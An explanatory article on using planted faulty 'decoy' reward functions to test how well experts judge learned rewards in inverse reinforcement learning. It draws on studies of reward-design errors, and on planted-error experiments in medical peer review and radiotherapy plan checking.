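# Decoy and perturbed reward functions as tests of expert reviewers

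## What is a decoy test, and why would reviewers of a learned reward need one?

A decoy test measures how well experts can judge a reward function, which is a rule that scores states, actions or routes and so defines what a robot or program should pursue. The organisers mix the reward function under review with others they know to be faulty (the decoys) and ask the experts to find the faulty ones. The experts' approval is evidence that a reward function is sound if they find most of the decoys without flagging sound functions, but not if they do no better than guessing.

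The test suits reward functions that a computer has learned from someone's behaviour, because these usually have no correct answer to check against. Researchers have tried several parts of the test separately, but no published study appears to have run the whole design with domain experts.

### Learning a reward from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and somebody has to decide what earns reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but choosing a reward for merging onto a motorway is harder. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sketch a hand-written rule that gives plus one when an action brings the speeds of two cars closer together and minus one when it pushes them apart. The rule leaves out other aspects of a good merge, such as the gap to the car behind, so the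 designer would have to keep tuning it.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. In one well-known application, engineers used recordings of an expert helicopter pilot to infer the pilot's preferences over 24 features, then used the result to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

The learned rewards that are easiest to read are weighted sums. The designer chooses some features φ, things one can measure about a state s and an action a, and the algorithm finds a weight w for each:

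R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Roboticists often work with costs instead. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the best route is the cheapest one. Take a delivery robot whose learned cost is 1 per metre travelled, plus 4 per metre near people, plus 2 per metre of rough ground. It has three routes to a customer's door:

| Route | Length | Near people | Rough ground | Cost |
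|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 m | 2 m | none | 10 + 8 = 18 |
| B | 14 m | none | none | 14 |
| C | 10 m | none | 3 m | 10 + 6 = 16 |

The robot takes B, the longest of the three. We assume in this example that these weights are correct. In a real project that assumption would be unjustified, which is a reason to review them.

The same numbers can also be shown as a cost map, which divides the ground into small cells and colours each by the cost of crossing a metre of it: 1 for clear pavement, 3 for rough ground, 5 near people. Viswanath, Sujit and Saripalli (2022) note in *CAMEL* that engineers often set these values by hand after several rounds of trial and error, and that different values can send a vehicle along different paths through the same terrain. The alternative is to learn the map from expert drives. *TravSUITE* (2026), a system for off-road robots, learns a cost and a maximum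 speed for every cell, aiming for a map on which the lowest-cost path closely matches the path the expert took.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose a computer had to learn the delivery robot's weights by watching a human operator choose route B over A and C. The weight for distance is fixed at 1, and the weights for people and rough ground are p and r. The weighted total is 10 + 2p for route A, 14 for B and 10 + 3r for C, so B has the lowest total whenever p is above 2 and r is above 4/3. The correct weights, p = 4 and r = 2, meet these conditions, but so do p = 40 and r = 2, or p = 2.25 and r = 2.

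The difference, which the recorded choice did not reveal, appears on the next errand. The robot must choose between a clear 20-metre route and a 10-metre route with 4 metres near people. The clear route has a penalty of 20. With the correct weight of 4, the short route has a penalty of 26, so the robot takes the clear one. With a weight of 2.25, the short route's penalty falls to 19, and the robot drives past the people.

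More recordings would narrow the range, but Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out to characterise all the reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal, and named degeneracy as a key issue. Arora and Doshi point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal and so "explains" every recording. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem inherently ill-posed.

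There is a formula for how much freedom remains. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with an expert who varies their actions somewhat instead of always taking the single best one. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, T(s′|s, a) the probability that s′ comes next, γ the discount on later rewards, and λ the strength of the taste for variety. Now choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. The expert's behaviour is optimal for the reward

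r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states. Since v was arbitrary, one number per state is free, and a world with a thousand states leaves a thousand numbers that no amount of watching this expert will settle. In the world where the expert acted, these differences never affect what is optimal (changes that leave a reward's ranking of behaviours alone are "equivalent changes", and a later section deals with them). But the formula contains T, the way that particular world responds to actions. Move the agent to a world that responds differently, and the terms in v may no longer cancel.

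Observing experts in two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity, up to a constant. But Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes something that evolves on its own, such as the weather, no number of experts is enough to identify an unrestricted reward. Restricting the reward to a few chosen features helps but does not guarantee identifiability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Keystroke Biomarkers in Parkinson's Disease* (2026) reports an identifiability failure in a model with only four parameters, which the researchers had to reformulate.

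### No answer key

A learned reward would be easy to check if the true reward were known. One could let an agent pursue the learned reward, score its behaviour on the true one, and measure how far it falls short of the expert. Arora and Doshi describe this measure and note that it requires knowing the true reward. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, point out that people turn to reward learning precisely where nobody can write the true reward down.

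Researchers therefore use substitute measures, mostly of how well the learned reward reproduces the expert's behaviour. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) explains that how crossable a patch of ground is depends on the robot, the terrain and the operator's preferences. None of these has a "canonical label", so the researchers score a cost map by how closely its paths follow routes that people drove. One of their supporting measures checks whether the driven route's cost is close to that of the lowest-cost route on the map. They warn that a map with the same cost everywhere, which contains no information, would get a perfect score on this measure.

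Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, inferred seven reward weights from the records of ventilated intensive-care patients. The inferred weights were far from equal, with two at 0.28 and 0.26 and another at 0.02. Yet on test records, a treatment policy based on them matched the doctors' combined decisions 53.9% of the time, and one based on seven equal weights matched 53.5% of the time. Weights do matter to some degree, since policies based on three randomly drawn sets matched only 14% to 24% of the time. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, conclude that a large range of weights may yield similar policies, perhaps because the components of the reward move together. For example, taking a patient off the ventilator too early upsets the vital signs and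 also adds hours on the machine.

An agent can also behave well under a faulty reward. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward function for a small grid world in which an agent earns 1 for reaching and covering a goal block. They expected the function to detect arrival, but it computed something closer to "1 if no goal block is visible, 0 otherwise". The two are equivalent as long as the agent hides the block by standing on it. When the researchers added a second goal block, the function's outputs were badly wrong, yet agents trained on it still did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. An object that deleted goal blocks would have exposed the fault, because the agent would have headed directly to it. Michaud and colleagues found the problem by examining the reward function itself with hand-made inputs, which is the argument for having someone review a learned reward directly.

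### What expert review amounts to now

In medicine, reviewing a learned reward usually means reading its weights or curves and asking whether they agree with clinical sense. The best argument for doing so comes from *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021). The team learned rewards from 9,404 intensive-care stays of patients treated for low blood pressure, once with a straight line for each measurement and once with a flexible curve. The two versions predicted clinicians' actions about equally well, at 74.8% and 74.7%, but plotting them against clinical guidelines revealed a difference that the accuracy figures had not. The straight-line version gave more reward for deeper coma and for lower systolic pressure, even though treatment aimed to raise that pressure.

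The flexible version's curves also gave oddly high reward to a systolic pressure around 200 and to low blood oxygen. Chang and colleagues attributed both to artefacts of the method, and they may well be right. But the people reading the plots had built the new method and knew which version produced each plot, so we can't know how they would have interpreted the same features in an unlabelled plot.

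Yu and colleagues likewise interpreted their own weights. They concluded that doctors prioritize keeping vital signs within range and avoiding extra hours on the ventilator. This sounds sensible, but the weights outperformed equal ones by only 0.4 percentage points. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) relearned a reward after discarding treatment courses that strayed from the consensus. They reported that the highest-scoring patient states in their sepsis data had moved closer to clinical norms. Heart rate had, but the average share of oxygen in the air these patients breathed had risen from 97% to 100%, which is further from normal. The way the researchers filled in missing measurements might explain the rise. Either way, a general impression that the results were plausible did not rule it out.

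Engineers do something similar with cost maps. *Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Traversability Analysis and Trajectory Planning* (2019) shows four learned maps. All four give a high cost to trees and bushes, but they differ on pits in the road. The researchers had trained them to show different driving behaviours, so a low cost for pits was sometimes intended. An engineer who saw only one of these maps could approve or reject it depending on what they thought the driver had been doing.

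A plausible-looking reward can mislead in flying as well. In *Quantifying Pilot Operational Deviations Based on Flight Data*, hand-set penalties that "appeared reasonable" scored 0.685 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, while a reward learned from expert flights scored 0.941.

These cases don't show that experts are bad judges of reward functions. Most involve researchers inspecting their own results, and the direct evidence on how well people judge rewards needs a separate section. But none of the cases includes a record of how often the same reviewer would have objected to a faulty reward. To see why that matters, suppose that 30 of every 100 learned rewards are faulty, and that two reviewers both write "looks right to me" when they approve one. The first reviewer objects to 90% of the faulty rewards and 10% of the sound ones. She approves 3 faulty rewards and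 63 sound ones, so her approval lowers the risk of a fault from 30% to under 5%. The second reviewer objects to 10% of the rewards he sees, whether they are faulty or sound. He approves 27 faulty rewards and 63 sound ones, so the risk after his approval is still 30%.

### The test, step by step

A decoy test tries to find out which of these two reviewers one has. In its basic form it goes like this:

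1. **Make the decoys.** The organisers change the learned reward on purpose so that it leads to worse behaviour. Such a change is a perturbation. For the delivery robot they might cut the weight for people from 4 to 1. Route A then costs 12, B still costs 14 and C 16, and the robot drives past the people on route A. Doubling all three weights would not do, since the robot would still take B and every other choice would stay the same too.
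2. **Mix them with sound reward functions,** all in the same format, whether that is a list of weights, a cost map or a set of routes.
3. **Hide the labels.** The reviewers do not know which items are decoys. Preferably the person running the session doesn't know either.
4. **Collect judgements.** Each reviewer marks each item as sound or faulty, without conferring.
5. **Score the answers.** The detection rate is the share of decoys that reviewers mark as faulty. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound reward functions that they mark as faulty.

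Both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are needed. Given six decoys and six sound items, a reviewer who marks five decoys and one sound item has a detection rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 17%. A reviewer who marks all twelve has a rate of 100% on both, which shows no ability to tell decoys from sound items. The detection rate also has to beat the chance rate, which is the detection rate that guessing alone would produce. For a reviewer who marks half the items at random, the chance rate is 50%.

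Step 2 is difficult because a project normally has one learned reward, and whether it is sound is the open question. If the organisers count it as sound and a reviewer objects, they will record a false alarm even though the reviewer may have found a real fault. Rescaled copies don't help, because they have the same faults as the original. To measure false alarms, it would be safer to include some reward functions from small problems where the right answer is known. The delivery robot example avoids this problem only because it assumes the weights are correct.

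### Measuring the reviewers or judging the reward

The same session can serve two purposes, which are easily confused. One is to measure how often the reviewers catch a planted fault and how often they report a fault that isn't there. These rates describe how these reviewers perform with this kind of display and these kinds of fault. They don't directly measure the learned reward. A later section discusses whether the catch rate carries over to faults that nobody planted.

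The other purpose is to test whether the learned reward stands out from faulty ones. A line-up suits this purpose. Each reviewer sees the learned reward among 19 decoys and picks the best of the 20. A random guess would pick the learned reward one time in 20, so if several experts independently pick it, luck is unlikely to explain the result.

If reviewers pick out the learned reward, how much this proves depends on the decoys. Suppose the learning algorithm had gone wrong and produced the weight of 2.25 for people, and all 19 decoys gave people a weight of zero. The experts would correctly pick 2.25 every time, but the robot would still drive past people on the second errand. If the reviewers cannot pick out the learned reward, it may be no better than the decoys, or the reviewers may be unable to tell the difference. Only a separate test of the reviewers, on items whose status the organisers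 know, can distinguish these explanations.

A comparison of this second kind sometimes needs no reviewers. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes a reward learned from quality scores for patients' courses of treatment. As a control, the researchers shuffled the scores among the patients and learned the reward again. The rewards from shuffled scores had only weak and inconsistent correlations with clinical outcomes, all below 0.12 in size, while the original reward correlated more strongly and consistently. This is good evidence that the learning procedure alone did not produce the original reward's agreement with outcomes. The researchers could make this comparison because hospitals record what happens to patients. The delivery robot's operators have no such record of how close to people is too close, so they would have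 to ask someone.

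## How well do people tell a good reward function from a faulty one?

Nobody seems to have measured how well domain experts tell a good reward function from a faulty one. Two searches of preprints and one of the wider web found no published decoy test of a learned reward. The closest experiments tested either people who build reinforcement-learning systems or members of the public. In the most similar one, most of the bad reward functions were earlier designers' honest mistakes rather than planted decoys.

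### Choosing between two reward functions

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, used a small game called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can't eat while thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger, and the best strategy averages about 96. A reward function for this game is just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Here is one of the pairs from the study:

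| State | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −5 | −5 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 1.5 |
| Fed but thirsty | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 5 | 5 |

Agents trained on A averaged about 32 steps without hunger, and agents trained on B averaged about 1. The two functions differ only in B's reward of 1.5 for every step on which the agent is hungry but not thirsty. An agent trained on B can therefore keep collecting reward by standing at the water and never looking for food.

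Eleven practitioners with experience in reinforcement-learning research read the game's rules, took a short quiz and played the game. Then they studied 12 recorded runs, presented as ranked from best to worst by a "domain expert". The researchers had actually generated the ranking from the number of steps without hunger. In each round, the participants saw two reward functions and had to choose the one that better matched the supposed expert's preferences.

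Given only the reward functions and the option of rewatching the ranked recordings, participants chose the better function 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. "Better" means that agents trained on the function scored higher on average across three learning algorithms, so a function could also be rated worse because agents learned slowly from it.

Individual scores varied widely. Six of the 11 people did no better than guessing, and three got every choice right. Each person made four unaided choices, so a guesser has a 1 in 16 chance of a perfect score, and three or more perfect scores among 11 guessers would happen only about 3% of the time. Some practitioners could evidently do the task. But the group made only about 44 choices in total, so its average of 65% is only about two standard errors above chance.

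Nearly all the pairs were hard in the same way. Muslimani and colleagues took them from functions that practitioners had written in an earlier study, plus rescaled or shifted versions. They favoured functions that differed in scale or that ranked the states by how good each one is at the moment. In all 12 published pairs, the better function gives the lower reward for being hungry but not thirsty. Anyone who knew to compare that one weight would have got every pair right, but most participants didn't know to do so. Their 65% score is therefore weak evidence of how often they would catch other kinds of fault.

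The task also differs from a decoy test in two ways. The participants were experts in reinforcement learning rather than in the subject of the reward, although this may not matter much in a game this simple. They also chose the better of two functions instead of looking for a planted fault, and they could not answer that both were faulty. That answer would often have been fair for a pair whose better function reaches 32 of a possible 96 steps.

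### Why a sensible-looking list of numbers can be wrong

The earlier study, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), helps to explain the 65%. The researchers asked 30 practitioners to write a reward function for Hungry-Thirsty, choose a learning algorithm and train the best agent they could in an hour. They found that 53% of the submitted functions failed to encode the task, meaning that an agent behaving optimally under the function would not play the game optimally.

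One participant gave 1 to being fed and not thirsty, as the best state, and −1 to being hungry and thirsty, as the worst. The participant thought being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger, so "hungry, not thirsty" got 0.3 and "fed but thirsty" got −0.35. Each number is defensible by itself, but the behaviour that earns the most reward under this function is drinking water forever.

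A rough calculation for the worst layout, where the food is nine steps from the water, shows why. The agent earns 0.3 a step on the way to the food, for a total of 2.7. It then eats for about ten steps on average before getting thirsty, which earns roughly 10. Walking back hungry and thirsty at −1 a step loses 9. The trip therefore earns 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 a step, assuming the agent never gets thirsty on the way to the food. If it stays at the water instead, it earns 0.3 on every step without thirst. Even if it is thirsty on one step in ten and loses 1 each time, it averages 0.17 a step.

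The participant had judged each state separately, but an agent maximises the total reward over time. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants judged states this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. They consider this the main cause of the faulty designs. A reviewer who reads weights the same way would approve the function that leads to endless drinking. This inference is based on how people write reward functions rather than how they review them, but the unaided choices in the later study fit it well.

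Some evidence points the other way. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared reward functions with goals, which simply describe the desired end state. Some of the tasks were close to a reviewer's job, because participants were given an objective and had to tell whether a particular behaviour could result from it. The researchers expected people without AI expertise to do better with goals, but they interpreted and wrote reward functions about as well as goals. Similar performance doesn't establish that they were good at either. The tasks were also deliberately intuitive, and actions always had the same result, whereas the practitioners in Hungry-Thirsty had to allow for thirst arriving at random.

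### A score for agreement with ranked behaviour

The 11 practitioners in the first study also made choices with help. Muslimani and colleagues had devised the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how far a reward function agrees with a person's ranking of behaviours. It starts from the pairs of behaviours that the person has compared. P is the number of pairs that the reward function puts in the same order as the person, and Q is the number that it puts in the opposite order. X₀ counts the pairs that are tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ counts those that are tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is

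(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

The measure runs from 1 for complete agreement to −1 for the reverse order. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number does not change it.

Their example is a car whose reward function gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option is a risky driver who arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes the other 10%, for an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function therefore ranks the options as safe drive, risky driver, parked car, crash. A person would probably rather stay parked than take a one in ten chance of crashing. Of the six possible pairs, that person and the reward function agree on five and disagree on one. With no ties, the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

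A dangerous reward function can score fairly well because the coefficient counts every disagreement equally, whether it concerns a crash or a slightly slow journey.

When the practitioners could see the coefficient, they chose the better function 93% of the time, and 95% when they also had a chart of the recordings on which the function and the expert disagreed. They found the task less tiring with help, rating the workload at 1.96 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.19 without it. Six participants spent longer on the unaided choices and still did worse on them.

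The large improvement isn't evidence of better judgement. The researchers used the number of steps without hunger both to derive the expert's ranking and to decide which function was better, so the coefficient came close to giving people the right answer. In a real project somebody has to rank the behaviours, and Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient may mislead if the ranking doesn't reflect what that person believes.

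A follow-up paper, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), set a harder task. Another 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. This time, one of the researchers acted as the domain expert and compared real pairs of video clips. All the participants saw 15 of these comparisons and the total reward that their current weights gave to each clip, so they could check whether the weights agreed with the expert on each pair. Six of them also saw the coefficient.

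The participants adjusted their weights until they were satisfied, which took 44 rounds on average with the coefficient and 50 without. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% in the group without it (p = 0.042).

Four of the five people averaged in the second figure did worse than it suggests. The standard error is 20 percentage points, which with so few people is possible only if one person's agents landed nearly every time and the other four people's almost never did. These four held advanced degrees and used reinforcement learning in their work, yet each settled on a reward function that failed to produce a competent pilot. They were designing reward functions rather than reviewing someone else's, but they in effect approved their own when they stopped adjusting them.

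### Understanding a reward function

Understanding a reward function is different from being able to tell whether it is right. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposed four tests of understanding. A person can describe in their own words how the robot makes decisions, pick the features it uses from a longer list and give them relative weights, choose the best of several behaviours by the robot's standards, or demonstrate the best behaviour themselves. The last test is scored by regret, which is how far the demonstration falls below the best available behaviour on the robot's reward function.

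The feature-picking test resembles a small decoy test, since its list mixes real features with false ones. Each feature counts as one item, and so does each comparison between two features' weights. The score is the number of items shared by the person's answer and the truth, divided by the number of different items in the two combined. The delivery robot from the first section uses distance, rough ground and people, with weights of 1, 2 and 4, which makes three features and three comparisons. Suppose someone picks distance, people and noise, and ranks people first and noise last. Their answer shares three items with the truth: distance, people, and the ranking of people above distance. The two combined contain nine different items, so the score is 3/9, or 0.33.

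Someone with a perfect score would know that the robot gives people the most weight and distance the least, but might not know whether it should, which is what a reviewer has to decide. These tests could still reveal why a review failed, because a reviewer who misreads the weights can hardly judge them.

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah predicted that weights would work better for simple problems and demonstrations of behaviour for complex ones. As the number of features grew, people understood the reward function less well and found the task more demanding. But showing them the reward function directly worked well at every level of complexity. The next best approach was to combine features into broader concepts, which also reduced the workload when there were many features. Both approaches present weights,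 so the results don't support the prediction that demonstrations would work better for complex problems, at least when complexity means the number of features.

Sanneman's *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023) reports a statistical analysis of four measures of how closely a person's reward function matches an agent's. She found two separate components. One was how similar the features and weights were, and the other was how similar the resulting behaviour was. If these can vary independently, a reviewer may read the weights correctly and still misjudge the behaviour they produce, as the practitioners in Hungry-Thirsty did.

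### Weights or behaviour

The alternative is to show reviewers what an agent does under the reward function. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested something like this on 100 members of the public. They trained four agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward function. One agent earned reward for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, a third for staying alive and the last for losing a life quickly. Participants had to work out which goal an agent was pursuing from one of four displays:

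| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A video of the agent playing from a similar position | 53.0% |
| A description and chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| A sentence naming its next action | 28.7% |
| A picture of what most influenced its next action | 22.5% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the video was clearly the most useful display. People who watched it were still wrong almost half the time, even though the researchers had designed the goals to produce visibly different play. Participants recognised the dot-eating agent only 40.5% of the time and often mistook it for the ghost-hunting one. If a decoy with one altered weight behaves almost like the original, its video will probably be harder to judge.

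Participants were generally overconfident, and how well they said they understood a display did not correlate with how accurately they used it. An expert's statement that they understood a cost map and found it convincing may be equally poor evidence that they judged it accurately.

Towers and colleagues didn't test a list of weights, so their results can't show that behaviour is the better display. No other experiment showed the same faulty reward functions to one group as weights and to another as behaviour. The experiments do suggest that each display suits different faults. A list of weights helps reviewers spot an entry that is obviously wrong, such as the extra reward for deeper coma that Chang and colleagues found in their intensive-care model, but it doesn't help them spot a reasonable-looking number that adds up to something absurd over 200 steps. If they saw the resulting behaviour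 instead, they would easily notice an agent that stands at the water all day.

But behaviour reveals a fault only in situations where the fault matters. The delivery robot with too low a weight for people took the correct route on its first errand and drove past people on its second. Booth and colleagues found the same problem in their study of 30 practitioners, where 25 wrote a function that worked when the food and water were close together, but only 14 wrote one that worked when they were at opposite corners. A reviewer who watched only the easy layout would have approved at least 11 functions that failed on the hard one.

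Reviewers' judgments can also depend on which algorithm trained the agent they are shown. Booth and colleagues trained agents on one reward function with two different learning algorithms. Over all of training, one algorithm's agents averaged 232,055 steps without hunger and the other's averaged 107. A reviewer shown the first kind of agent would probably approve the function, while one shown the second would reject it. The organisers can avoid this in a small problem by calculating the best behaviour exactly, but in a large one they may have to show agents from several algorithms.

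Showing reviewers both weights and behaviour may help them. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, gave 124 non-experts different explanations of an agent that played a simple strategy game. Only the group that had both a map of the agent's attention and a breakdown of its expected rewards understood the agent significantly better than the group with no explanation. The parallel is loose, because neither display was a list of weights or a video. Two displays also give the reviewer more work, and in the experiments on reward explanations, fuller information went with a higher workload.

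If reviewers judge a reward function by watching behaviour, somebody has to choose which situations they see. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites Amitai and Amir's argument that a few recordings cannot easily summarise an agent's general behaviour, and their proposal to show the moments where two agents disagree. The organisers of a decoy test could easily find such moments because they have both the original reward function and the altered one. In a real review there is no second function to compare with, so nobody knows which situations would expose the fault. If the organisers choose recordings that reveal their decoys, the experts will catch more of them than they would of real faults. Choosing the situations before making the decoys would avoid this.

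## What happened when other fields planted faults for expert reviewers?

Medical researchers have come much closer to a decoy test than reward researchers have. They have put known errors into journal papers and treatment plans, given these to the people who normally check such work, and counted how many errors those people found. Journal reviewers found about a third of the major errors and medical physicists about two thirds, but in one experiment the detection rates for individual errors ranged from 0% to 93%. These percentages can't predict how a reward review would go, because papers and treatment plans are too different from reward functions. The kinds of fault that experts missed, and their reasons for missing them, are more likely to carry over.

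### Journal papers with nine planted errors

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes the largest of these experiments, which took place at the BMJ, a general medical journal. The researchers took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. They sent the papers to reviewers one at a time, several months apart. Each request looked much like an ordinary one from the journal, but the researchers told the reviewers that the papers were part of a study.

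The trial enrolled 607 reviewers. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. Individuals varied a good deal. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, so finding only one error was common, as was finding four.

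In all three papers, reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error, meaning that the trial had not really assigned participants by chance. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper named this error, compared with under 40% of those who did not reject it. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of the study.

On the second paper, reviewers who had received no training found an average of 2.13 of the nine major errors, or 24%, yet 76% of them recommended rejection, which the researchers considered the appropriate response. The same reviewers would therefore score 24% or 76% depending on whether they were graded on the errors they found or on their verdicts.

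Neither figure is a good estimate of how often these reviewers would catch a single major error. The verdicts overstate this rate, because a paper with nine major errors gives a reviewer nine chances to object, while a decoy with one altered weight gives only one. A reviewer with an independent 24% chance of spotting each error would spot at least one of the nine 92% of the time. The error counts probably understate the rate, because some reviewers stop once they have found enough to condemn the paper. A reviewer in another BMJ experiment, with eight planted errors, described doing this in a letter to Times Higher Education. The reviewer had listed three fatal flaws, judged the paper unpublishable and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted, so the editors would have counted at least five misses.

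Training helped a little. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop, another received a home-study package, and a third got nothing. On the second paper, the trained groups found 2.96 and 3.14 major errors on average, about one more than the untrained group. Six months later the gap had shrunk, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's initial performance. About four in five of the trained reviewers had expected their reviews to improve.

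The current review of such trials is *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical research. It covers ten trials and concludes that training may have little or no effect on the quality of reviews. For planted errors it relies on a single trial of 418 reviewers, in which trained people found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained people 2.7. These numbers closely match those from the last round of the BMJ trial, so they probably come from that trial and don't independently confirm it. Cochrane rates the certainty of this result as low.

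Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. On the second paper, 92% of the home-study group and 84% of the workshop group did so. But all three papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have been right every time. The trained reviewers named more of the planted errors, which suggests that some of the improvement was real. Because the set included no sound papers, nobody can tell whether training also made reviewers more likely to reject good work.

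These results give little reason to expect that a short briefing would fix poor reward reviews. But the BMJ course covered all of trial appraisal, while the practitioners who wrote faulty reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty mostly made one mistake. They judged each state separately and forgot that rewards add up. A lesson on that mistake might work better than a general course, though no one appears to have tried it on people reviewing reward functions.

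### Radiotherapy plans

A radiotherapy plan resembles a learned reward more closely than a journal paper does. It consists of numerical settings and a map of the radiation dose across the patient's body, and an expert has to decide whether they do what the doctor intended. A medical physicist normally checks the plan before treatment begins.

To measure how well this check works, Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, made six mock treatment charts containing 17 errors, which they chose from records of real incidents for their frequency and severity. Eight physicists took part, and at least six of them reviewed each chart. They caught the errors in 67% of reviews (95% confidence interval 58% to 75%), but some errors were far easier to catch than others. The isocentre in this table is the point at which the radiation beams meet:

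| Planted error | Reviews that caught it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong isocentre in a computed X-ray image | 93% | 70–99% |
| Planned dose differs from prescribed dose | 92% | 67–99% |
| Invalid quality-assurance check | 85% | 58–96% |
| Wrong isocentre in the planning software | 38% | 18–64% |
| Wrong CT scan | 0% | 0–39% |

The average detection rate would be a poor guide to how well a panel of reviewers performs. None of the six physicists noticed that a plan used the wrong CT scan. If each had independently had a 67% chance of catching any given error, all six would have missed it only about once in 800 times. Extra reviewers help with faults that only some people see, but add little when everyone overlooks the same thing. A decoy test should therefore report a separate detection rate for each kind of fault.

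The gap between 93% and 38% suggests that how well the same experts catch similar faults can depend on what they are looking at, although the two isocentre errors may differ in other ways besides where they appeared.

A checklist can help reviewers find faults they would otherwise miss. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, asked eight physicists to review ten plans from the Radiation Planning Assistant, an automated system then under development. Five of the plans contained errors. The physicists found 27 of a possible 40 errors, or 68%. Two weeks later they reviewed ten new plans with a 90-item checklist and found 35 of 40, or 88%.

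When a plan had the wrong normalisation, which makes the dose too high or too low, 25% of the physicists noticed without the checklist and 75% noticed with it. This error is easy to overlook because the dose map can have the right pattern at the wrong level. A similar problem arises in a reward function if only some of its weights change. Suppose the delivery robot's weights for people and rough ground fell from their correct values of 4 and 2 to 1 and 0.5, while the weight for distance stayed at 1. The weight for people would still be twice the weight for rough ground, so a reviewer comparing those two would see nothing wrong. But route C's total penalty would now be 11.5 and route B's 14, so the robot would take the rough route C instead of the clear route B.

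Part of the physicists' improvement may have come from practice, since they all did the unaided reviews first. The checklist also had an advantage it would lack against unexpected faults, because Nealon and colleagues used the same analysis of likely failures to write it and to choose the planted errors. Half of the plans had no planted error, so the experiment could have shown whether the checklist caused false alarms, but the published results cover only the planted errors that people found.

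A second experiment avoided the practice problem by randomly assigning trainee physicists to review plans with or without a shorter, 18-item checklist. The eight without it found 53% of the errors and the six with it found 70%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The paper also reports that the trainees without the checklist found an average of 2.9 out of five errors, which is 58% and would make the gain smaller.

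Experience mattered much more for spotting plans in which the radiation did not cover the target region as prescribed than for spotting the other errors. Half of the experienced physicists noticed this problem without a checklist, and all of them did with one. None of the trainees noticed it without the checklist, and only one of six did with it. Nealon and colleagues point out that these regions are difficult to make out by eye. A checklist can remind a trainee to look at the coverage, but the trainee still has to recognise bad coverage. Inexperience may not be the whole explanation, because the trainees also spent less time on each plan, and only 29% of them had gone through all the training material, compared with 60% of the physicists.

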